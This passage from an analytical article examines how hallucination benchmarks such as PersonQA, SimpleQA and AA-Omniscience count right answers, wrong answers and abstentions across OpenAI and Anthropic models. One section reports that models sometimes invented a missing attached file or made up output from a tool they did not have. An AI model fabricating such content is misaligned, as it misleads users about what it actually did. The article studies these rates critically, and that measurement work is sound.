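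Publishing some of the questions could have let developers train on them. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on public and private questions for 86 models when version 1.1 came out. The correlation was 0.991, and on average models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign that they had an advantage there.

### A different leader on each measure

On version 1.1, the highest net score, the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate belong to three different models. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published ones.

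| Model | Accuracy | Error rate over all questions | Error rate over non-correct responses | Net score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 (highest) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% (highest) | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 48% | at most 4% | 4% (lowest) | at most 46 |

The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its net score, which is outside the top three and so is at most 46, the third-placed model's score. Gemini 4 Argon therefore has the lowest hallucination rate but gets fewer than half of the questions right.

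Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It comes out ahead only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good. When they attempt an answer, both models are wrong much less often than the models of 2025. At most 7% of Carbon's attempted answers are wrong, and at most 24% of Fable 5.1's, compared with close to 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader when the benchmark launched.

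A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a very low rate. In September, before version 1.1, the lowest rate on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Among models whose parameters are public, accuracy tends to rise with size, but the hallucination rate follows no such pattern. A model this small probably answers few questions correctly and abstains on almost all the others.

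Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking based on nine tests. It leaves out the net score and enters two components separately: accuracy, with a weight of 10% of the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. AA-Omniscience can therefore add up to 15 points to a model's score out of 100:

contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

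A model that always abstains gets 5 of the 15 points because its hallucination rate is zero. GPT-5 (high) would get 4.9 based on its launch figures. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, which ranks them in the same order as their net scores do.

Because of the separate weights, an accurate model that seldom abstains can lose Index points by answering more questions correctly. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones, and 10 abstentions or partial answers. If an update led it to answer 5 of those 10 correctly and changed nothing else, its net score would rise from 46 to 51. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% (22 / 32) to 81% (22 / 27), and its contribution to the Index would fall from 8.36 to 8.23 points.

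The general condition follows from the formula. Write C for accuracy, H for the hallucination rate and W for the share of all questions answered wrongly, so that H = W / (1 − C). If W stays fixed while C rises, the contribution changes at the rate

10 − 5W / (1 − C)² = 10 − 5H / (1 − C)

This is negative whenever H > 2(1 − C). At an accuracy of 68%, the threshold is a hallucination rate of 64%, which Fable 5.1 exceeds. The loss is tiny on a 100-point index, and a model that corrected its wrong answers would still gain. But the formula can penalize a model for replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer, which the net score never does.

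### Blocked questions that another model answers

Two of the top three net scores on version 1.1, those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, are labeled "default fallback", meaning each combines answers from more than one model. Anthropic screens requests to its Fable models for potentially harmful subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a filter flags a question, the Fable model does not answer it. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they turn on a fallback, which sends the question to another Claude model.

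Artificial Analysis ran its tests with the fallback on. In its June test of Fable 5, 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions went to Opus 4.8, and the published net score of 40 includes those answers. For Fable 5.1, the blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) across the whole Intelligence Index. That figure is a share of text rather than of questions, so it can't be compared directly with the 9%.

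The alternative is to leave the fallback off and record each refusal. The AA-Omniscience grader would class a refusal as an abstention, which would change the hallucination rate more than the net score. Fable 5's later figures were 65.4% right and 22.0% wrong. Suppose Opus 4.8 handled 9 of every 100 questions, getting 4 right and 2 wrong, roughly in line with its overall record. If those 9 counted as abstentions, accuracy would fall to 61.4% and the net score from 43.4 to 41.4, while the hallucination rate would drop from 63.6% to about 52%. The model would look much more cautious, although the extra abstentions would come from a safety filter, regardless of whether it knew the answers.

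This choice affects scores even more on tests that concentrate on blocked subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th.

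The blended score is the right one for a customer who uses Fable with the same fallback, because it covers the answers that customer would get. It is less useful for measuring Fable's own knowledge or whether it abstains at the right times. The score can also go out of date without any change to the model, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

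## OpenAI o3 and Claude Mythos 5.1: more right answers and more wrong ones

In April 2025, dozens of headlines announced that OpenAI's newest reasoning models hallucinated more than the previous one. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* (2025) gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. The figures came from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which also gives accuracy rates of 59% for o3, 36% for o4-mini and 47% for o1. So o3 gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than o1. In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same combination, on a smaller scale, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

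The headlines were based on PersonQA, an internal test that OpenAI describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details about it, so outsiders don't know how many questions it has or how OpenAI chose them. Willison also wasn't sure the result was interesting enough for so many headlines.

### What the PersonQA percentages are shares of

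In the card, OpenAI explains the hallucination rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated", without giving a denominator. It says PersonQA measures "the model's accuracy on attempted answers", which suggests that the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of attempted answers. But the two rates would then add up to about 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%.

Two readings of the percentages are still arithmetically possible. If both are shares of all questions, o1 abstained from the remaining 37%. If accuracy is a share of all questions but the hallucination rate is a share of attempted answers, o1 attempted 56% of the questions (47 / 0.84) and got 9% of all questions wrong.

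OpenAI's GPT-5 card, published four months later, is the best evidence for the first reading, because its hallucination rate on SimpleQA is a share of all questions. OpenAI probably used the same definition in April. If so, the PersonQA results work out as follows.

| Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate over all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
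| Error rate over attempted answers | 16 / 63 = 25.4% | 33 / 92 = 35.9% | 48 / 84 = 57.1% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 16 / 53 = 30.2% | 33 / 41 = 80.5% | 48 / 64 = 75.0% |
| Net score (× 100) | +31 | +26 | −12 |

Techzine reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. That is right when the rate is calculated over all questions, but the ratio is 1.4 over attempted answers and 2.7 over non-correct responses. The model with the highest rate also depends on the denominator. It is o4-mini over all questions and over attempted answers, but o3 over non-correct responses, because o3 abstained from a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right.

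The results don't show that reasoning makes models hallucinate, since o1 is a reasoning model too. *The Un-leaderboard* (Anand, 2025), a collection of figures that developers have published about their own models, lists an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 was wrong slightly more often than o1 over all questions (19% against 16%) but less often over attempted answers (19.6% against 25.4%). The two models also differ in size and in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. That would take a comparison of otherwise similar models with and without it, which AbstentionBench attempts.

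### More answers or less reliable answers

Since the error rate over all questions is the attempt rate multiplied by the error rate over attempted answers, it can rise because a model answers more often, because its answers are less reliable, or both. From o1 to o3, the attempt rate rose by 29 points, from 63% to 92%, and the error rate over attempted answers rose by 10.5 points. The increase of 17 points in wrong answers splits up like this:

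| Source of the increase | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, at o1's error rate | 29 × 25.4% | 7.4 |
| Higher error rate, at o1's number of attempts | 63 × 10.5% | 6.6 |
| Higher error rate on the additional attempts | 29 × 10.5% | 3.0 |
| Total | | 17.0 |

The last 3 points of the rise depend on both changes together, so they can be attributed to either one. Answering more often therefore accounts for 7 to 10 points and the higher error rate for the rest, or about half each. If the hallucination rate in the card is instead a share of attempted answers, the error rate doubled, from 16% to 33%, and matters more.

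OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This could explain the whole rise, including the higher error rate over attempted answers. Suppose o3 answered every question that o1 answered, with the same results, and also answered another 29 out of every 100 questions. It would have got 12 of these right and 17 wrong. Its error rate over attempted answers would then be higher than o1's, even though it was just as reliable on the questions both models answered. The additional questions are ones o1 abstained from, so they are probably harder. Any model that lowers its threshold for answering moves along its trade-off curve in the same way.

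The published figures are equally consistent with another explanation, that o3 also gets wrong some questions that o1 got right. To distinguish between the explanations, OpenAI would have to publish results for each question or adjust the models until they attempted the same number of questions. OpenAI writes in the system card that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results".

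Whether o3's 29 additional answers help a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At the usual penalty of one point per wrong answer, o3's net score is 5 points below o1's. The two models tie when a wrong answer does about 0.7 times (12/17) as much harm as a right answer does good.

The card has SimpleQA results for the same models, and there the change in the number of wrong answers was smaller.

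| SimpleQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 49% |
| Error rate over all questions | 44% | 51% |
| Abstained | 9% | about 0% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 48.4% | 51% |
| Net score (× 100) | +3 | −2 |

OpenAI calls the effect "minor" on SimpleQA and "more pronounced" on PersonQA. Wrong answers rose by 7 points on SimpleQA and 17 on PersonQA, which fits that description. But o1 already answered 91% of the SimpleQA questions, so o3 had little room to answer more. Its additional answers there were worse than those on PersonQA, with 2 right for every 7 wrong. The net score fell by 5 points on both tests, so the effect was about equally large by that measure.

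#### The case of o4-mini

The explanation that fits o3, that it makes more claims, does not fit o4-mini. Compared with o1, o4-mini attempted 21 more questions per 100 but gave 11 fewer right answers and 32 more wrong ones. Making more claims can't by itself reduce the number of right answers. The higher attempt rate accounts for 5 to 12 points of the rise in wrong answers, and the higher error rate among attempted answers accounts for the other 20 to 27. o4-mini also made fewer claims than o3 but got more of them wrong.

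For o4-mini, OpenAI gives a different reason, that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains o4-mini's lower accuracy, but not why it answered so many of the questions it couldn't get right. If it had abstained as readily as o1 did when it lacked the right answer, it would have answered about 19% of all questions wrongly (30.2% of the 64% it didn't get right) instead of 48%. Small models can abstain often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on half of SimpleQA. So o4-mini's high rate comes from both limited knowledge and a tendency to answer anyway.

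### Anthropic's closed-book results

Anthropic also publishes system cards, and its recent ones grade closed-book answers as correct, incorrect or abstained. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, covers SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, an internal set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard, and ECLeKTic, a Google benchmark in twelve languages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safety filters, and only vetted organizations get Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic ran the factual tests on Mythos, largely avoiding cases where a filter blocks a question and another model answers it.

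Anthropic also reports the net score. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models' net scores mainly by abstaining when uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by getting more questions right. Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four tests, but on three of them Opus 4.8 had a lower share of incorrect answers, which Anthropic calls "the most direct measure of factual hallucination".

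The next two cards report only one of the four tests, the public part of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a net score of 49 on a scale from −100 to 100. Accuracy was "11% higher" than for Opus 4.8, and the hallucination rate was "6% higher". In September, Anthropic reported a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1, slightly below that of Mythos 5.

The text of the cards doesn't state the shares of right and wrong answers, but the attempt rate is enough to recover them. With only three grades,

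accuracy = (attempt rate + net score) / 2

error rate over all questions = (attempt rate − net score) / 2

Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the July card, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each answered 93% of the questions. His *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2%. The table below follows from these figures. The Opus 4.8 column assumes that Anthropic's "11%" and "6%" are percentage points, which is the more natural reading but not the only one.

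| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 71% | 75–77.5% | 77.5% |
| Abstained | 24% | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Error rate over all questions | 16% | 22% | 15.5–18% | 20.5% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 21% | 24% | 17–19% | 21% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 40% | 76% | 69–72% | 91% |
| Net score (× 100) | 44 | 49 | 57–62 | 57 |

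The ranges for Mythos 5 come from what Anthropic reports about its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had a lower net score, so Mythos 5's net score was above 57. Mythos 5.1 also got more questions right, so Mythos 5's accuracy was below 77.5%, which puts its net score below 62.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are unusually easy to compare because they attempted the same share of the questions. Per 100 questions, Mythos 5 gave 4 to 6.5 fewer wrong answers than Opus 5 and correspondingly more right ones. A difference in willingness to answer can't explain this advantage.

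Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 show how badly a single rate can mislead. About 21% of each model's attempted answers were wrong, but Mythos 5.1 attempted 98% of the questions and Opus 4.8 only 76%. Mythos 5.1 was at least as reliable when it answered, and it answered far more. Artificial Analysis, which divides by non-correct responses, would nonetheless give Mythos 5.1 a hallucination rate of about 91% and Opus 4.8 one of about 40% on these counts. (Its own figures come from a different set-up. It measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Fable 5.1, about ten points below Anthropic's result for the same underlying model.)

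The move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 resembles the move from o1 to o3, with a better outcome. Per 100 questions, Opus 5 answered 17 more than Opus 4.8, with 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, so its net score rose by 5 points. On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1, so its net score fell by 5 points. Some of Opus 5's additional right answers may reflect greater knowledge, since it is a newly trained model, not Opus 4.8 with a lower threshold for answering.

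Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the attempt rate rose by 5 points, and wrong answers made up at least half of that increase. Mowshowitz attributes the lack of improvement to overconfidence. That may be right, but counts of right and wrong answers don't measure confidence. A model could assign its best guess only a 30% chance of being right and still give it, because its training never penalized a wrong answer more than an abstention.

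Being more willing to answer is a bigger drawback when no right answer is available. Anthropic also gave its models 500 prompts that referred to something missing, such as a file the user had not attached. The honest response is to ask for the missing item. Mythos 5 avoided inventing it 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Another 500 prompts asked for a tool that the model did not have, such as one for running code. Mythos 5 avoided making up a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8 and 85% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic links these results to the factual tests by saying that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps on questions it may know but hurts on tasks it can't do.

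### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a rate p measured on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The true rate (the rate on an unlimited supply of similar questions) lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. To compare two models, a tester needs the standard error of the difference between their rates. If the measurements are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than two of these standard errors could easily be due to chance.

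On Anthropic's 500 prompts with missing references, Mythos 5's result was 82%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and Opus 4.8's was 91%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The 9-point gap is more than four times its standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the unavailable tools, the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.2, and Anthropic reasonably calls those two results comparable.

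#### Why fewer attempts mean a larger error

For the error rate over attempted answers, n is the number of attempts, because abstentions provide no information about how often the model's answers are wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong. The standard error is 2.0 points if the model answers all 600 questions on a test and 4.0 points if it answers only 150. A very cautious model therefore needs a much longer test for the same precision.

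The error rate over non-correct responses has the same problem in reverse, because its denominator is small when a model answers many questions correctly. On a test of 600 questions, Mythos 5.1's rate of 91% would be based on about 135 responses.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of questions in PersonQA, so outsiders can't calculate standard errors for the 2025 figures. They can still work out how many questions a comparison of o1 and o3 needs, which depends on the denominator. The 17-point difference in error rate over all questions would exceed two standard errors with about 50 questions, while the 10.5-point difference over attempted answers would need about 200. PersonQA could therefore be large enough to establish that o3 gives more wrong answers than o1, but too small to establish that its answers are less reliable.

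#### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

The net score needs a slightly different formula, because each question can contribute 1, 0 or −1. Squaring these gives 1 for every attempted question and 0 for every abstention, so the average square is the attempt rate, and

standard error of the net score = √((attempt rate − net score²) / n)

with both written as fractions of 1. The public part of AA-Omniscience had 600 questions when Anthropic ran its tests. For Mythos 5.1, that gives √((0.98 − 0.57²) / 600) = 0.033, or 3.3 points on the scale from −100 to 100. The table applies these formulas to the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, treating the two measurements as independent.

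| Measure | Change in points | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | −5 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy | 0 to +2.5 | 2.4 |
| Error rate over all questions | +2.5 to +5 | 2.2 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | +1.5 to +4 | 2.3 |
| Net score (× 100) | −5 to 0 | 4.5 |

The fall in abstentions, from about 42 questions to 12, is more than four standard errors and almost certainly real. The slightly lower net score could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic describes the difference as "within error bars". The rise in accuracy could also be due to chance. The rise in the error rate over all questions is between one and just over two standard errors, so it is uncertain.

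These standard errors are probably too large, because both models answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the models are compared. Suppose Mythos 5.1 was wrong on 40 questions that Mythos 5 did not get wrong, and Mythos 5 was wrong on 20 that Mythos 5.1 did not get wrong. The net change is 20 questions, or 3.3 points. Only the 60 questions on which the models differ contribute to the uncertainty, so the standard error is about √60 / 600, or 1.3 points. The change would then be more than two and a half standard errors, compared with one and a half if the tester ignored the pairing. Anthropic has the question-level results for this calculation, and readers could do it too if Anthropic published the number of questions on which the models differ.

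In a larger test, Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on all 6,000 questions. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, slightly more than two standard errors even without pairing. This supports Anthropic's results for both, although safety filters had passed some of the questions to other Claude models.

None of these calculations covers differences in prompts, graders or settings. Repeating a test on the same questions also doesn't measure the sampling error that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs of AA-Omniscience changed net scores by less than half a point, but with 6,000 questions the standard error from sampling is about one point for a model like Fable 5.1. A reader who wants to know how the model does on professional questions in general needs the larger figure, because the smaller one is only right for predicting the score on the next run of the same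 test.

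## The open-rubric experiment: telling models what an error costs

Tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't state the penalty for an error, so part of the gap between two models' hallucination rates comes from how confident each model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an "open rubric". When they tried this on four leading models, the models' accuracies and net scores changed, and so did the ranking of three of them.

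### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, whenever

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. The last column of the table gives the expected score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

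| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A penalty of 0 for wrong answers gives ordinary accuracy, under which any guess is worth making, and a penalty of 1 gives the net score. The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work, and OpenAI points out that some standardized tests have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Students taking these tests know about the deduction, and Kalai and colleagues want to tell language models the penalty too.

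The same threshold can be expressed on different scoring scales. In their prompts, Kalai and colleagues describe it as a reward for abstaining. At t = 75%, an abstention counts as 75% correct and a wrong answer earns nothing. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t points for a right answer and subtract t points for a wrong one. All these versions favor the same decisions but produce different scores. Take a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. At a threshold of 75%, it scores −50 with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, −12.5 on Terven and colleagues' scale and 62.5 on the reward scale, where a model that always abstained would get 75. All the scores below use the penalty scale, in points per 100 questions, so that constant abstention scores zero.

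### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

Most well-known benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each cover a single benchmark, SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level academic questions). Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score.

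The exception is WildBench, which uses real users' requests and has a grader model score each response from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer that contains an invented fact.

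OpenAI concludes that a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks have to change. The survey supports this for the headline leaderboards of mid-2025, but its sample is small and dated. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year, and Artificial Analysis now gives some weight to a low hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index.

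### Four models and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so they don't present the results as a controlled comparison between developers. The paper names GPT-5, but the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2, which leaves some doubt about which model was tested. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they probably describe the same run.

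When the researchers didn't tell models how answers would be scored, they collected one set of answers and scored it at each penalty. When they did tell them, they asked the questions again for each penalty. They also tested a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The idea is that invented facts tend to vary from one answer to the next. For example, when OpenAI asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong.

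In each cell below, the first score is without the check and the second is with it.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

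When models aren't told how they will be scored, the check lowers every model's accuracy (the L = 0 column) by 3 to 13 points and raises every net score by 7 to 23 points. Both measures score the same answers, so a developer's decision to keep the check would depend on which one they used.

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the responses that are neither correct nor wrong are abstentions. These figures can be off by about a point because the published scores are rounded.

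| Unstated scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate over attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 45% → 37% |

With the check, all four models answered less often, and a smaller share of their attempted answers were wrong. For each right answer it removed, the check removed about two wrong ones with Gemini 3 Pro and about four with GPT-5. It is worth using on any of these models if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

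When the models are told the scoring rule, the check raises every score in the table, and Kalai and colleagues found the same at penalties of 3 and 9. The gains at L = 0 come from a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The researchers made this change because the instructions at L = 0 forbid abstaining, and a check that abstains could not have raised accuracy. They argue that a system can switch methods in this way only if it knows the penalty. That is fair, but at L = 1 the check helped all four models even when they weren't told the rule, so penalizing errors was enough for that result.

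Even without the check, stating the penalty raised all four models' net scores at L = 1, by amounts ranging from 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 20 for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above GPT-5, and GPT-5 above Grok 4, when the scoring was unstated, but this order reversed when it was stated. The gaps are small, though the gap between Claude and Grok is more than two standard errors in both conditions. Claude apparently led at first because it abstained more readily by default, an advantage that shrank once all the models were told that an error would lose them a point.

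### Accuracy when every model has to guess

At a stated penalty of zero, the instructions tell the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three models, which had abstained on 7% of questions or fewer, gained a point at most. Under ordinary prompts Claude trailed GPT-5 by 12 points, and when both had to guess it trailed by 4. About two thirds of the apparent gap in knowledge was therefore a difference in willingness to answer. (Epoch AI, a research organization, also tells models to guess when it runs SimpleQA Verified.)

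The effect on GPT-5-mini was larger, because under ordinary prompts it abstained on most questions.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, ordinary prompt | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Error rate over all questions | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 56.5% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 79.7% |

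A short instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's error rate over all questions. It also put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). When both models guess, they have nearly the same hallucination rate, whichever denominator a tester chooses. The large difference between them under ordinary prompts comes almost entirely from when they abstain.

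The second run also adds a point to GPT-5-mini's trade-off curve. The model answered about 62 more questions per 100 and, assuming its answers to the other questions stayed about the same, got about 6 of them right, or 9%. So in the first run it was mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer in that run. For Claude, the same calculation gives 27% for the withheld questions and 55% for the others. Claude's abstentions were selective too, but more of the answers it withheld would have been right.

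Most of the paper's authors have ties to OpenAI, and this comparison favors the company's newer model over its older one. The code and questions are public, so others can check the result. The paper's broader claim, that accuracy leaderboards keep hallucination rates high, goes beyond the experiment. The results show that a developer guided by accuracy would have a reason to reject the check, but they don't show that developers have rejected such methods for this reason.

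### Below zero at high penalties

Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. They still did not abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question.

A little algebra shows what a negative score means. If a model attempts a share A of the questions and a share r of its attempts are right, its average score per question is

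A × (r − (1 − r) × L) = A × (r − t) / (1 − t)

The score is negative exactly when r is below t. Since A can't exceed 1, the score also sets an upper limit on r. The stated scores in the table are as quoted by Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, and the rest are calculated from the outcomes above.

| Model | L = 3, unstated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, unstated | L = 9, stated | Attempts right at L = 9, stated |
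|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about −10 | −5 | about −180 | −150 | at most 75% |
| GPT-5 | about −80 | −31 | about −350 | −134 | at most 77% |
| Grok 4 | about −90 | −17 | about −370 | −119 | at most 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about −50 | −20 | about −230 | −101 | at most 80% |

The models clearly responded to the stated penalty. Grok 4 would have lost about 370 points per 100 questions with its ordinary answers, but it lost 119 when the prompt stated the penalty. The instructions told the models to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, yet no more than 75% to 80% of their answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the questions it attempted barely improved. Its score at L = 1 implies that at least 73% of its attempts were right, so raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased that share by at most about two percentage points.

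Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. That is the natural reading, but a model could also estimate its chances well and fail to apply the threshold, and the scores can't distinguish the two. SimpleQA's writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so a model whose 90% confidence is justified on everyday questions may be right less often on these. High penalties also magnify the effect of faulty questions. At L = 9, each percentage point of answers that moves from right to wrong lowers the score by 10 points per 100 questions. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, as its creators estimate, that could lower a model's score by about 30 points, far less than the 101 to 150 points that the four models lost.

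### Why calibration error is not a hallucination rate

Calibration error measures overconfidence, but some readers treat it as a hallucination rate. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam reports it next to accuracy and describes it as loosely indicative of hallucination. For most models, it was above 70%.

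Kalai and colleagues reject calibration error as a hallucination metric and give two counterexamples. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

A model that gives every answer 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but 60% of its answers are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model withholds every answer with a confidence below 90%, at most about 10% of the answers it gives will be wrong. But good calibration doesn't protect a user who receives every answer and ignores the stated confidence or never sees it.

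### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Other researchers have tested whether models act on a stated penalty, with less encouraging results. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Abstention stayed close to zero even at a penalty of 100, where the confidence threshold for answering is 99%.

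Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. As the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their decisions about whether to answer also barely changed, even when the researchers explicitly told them to base those decisions on their confidence.

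They then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer that a model had given despite stating too little confidence for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, this raised the scores of all ten models in their main comparison. They take this as evidence that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. Even so, all ten models still scored below zero because they overestimated their chances. Their average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94% on questions that they mostly got wrong.

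It isn't clear why Kalai and colleagues' four models responded to the stakes when the other two teams' models did not. One possible reason is that the other teams stated a penalty and left each model to work out the threshold, but a penalty wording seemed to work about as well when Kalai and colleagues tried it on a small scale. The types of question also differed, and a model may be less likely to abstain on a calculation or a multiple-choice question than on an obscure fact.

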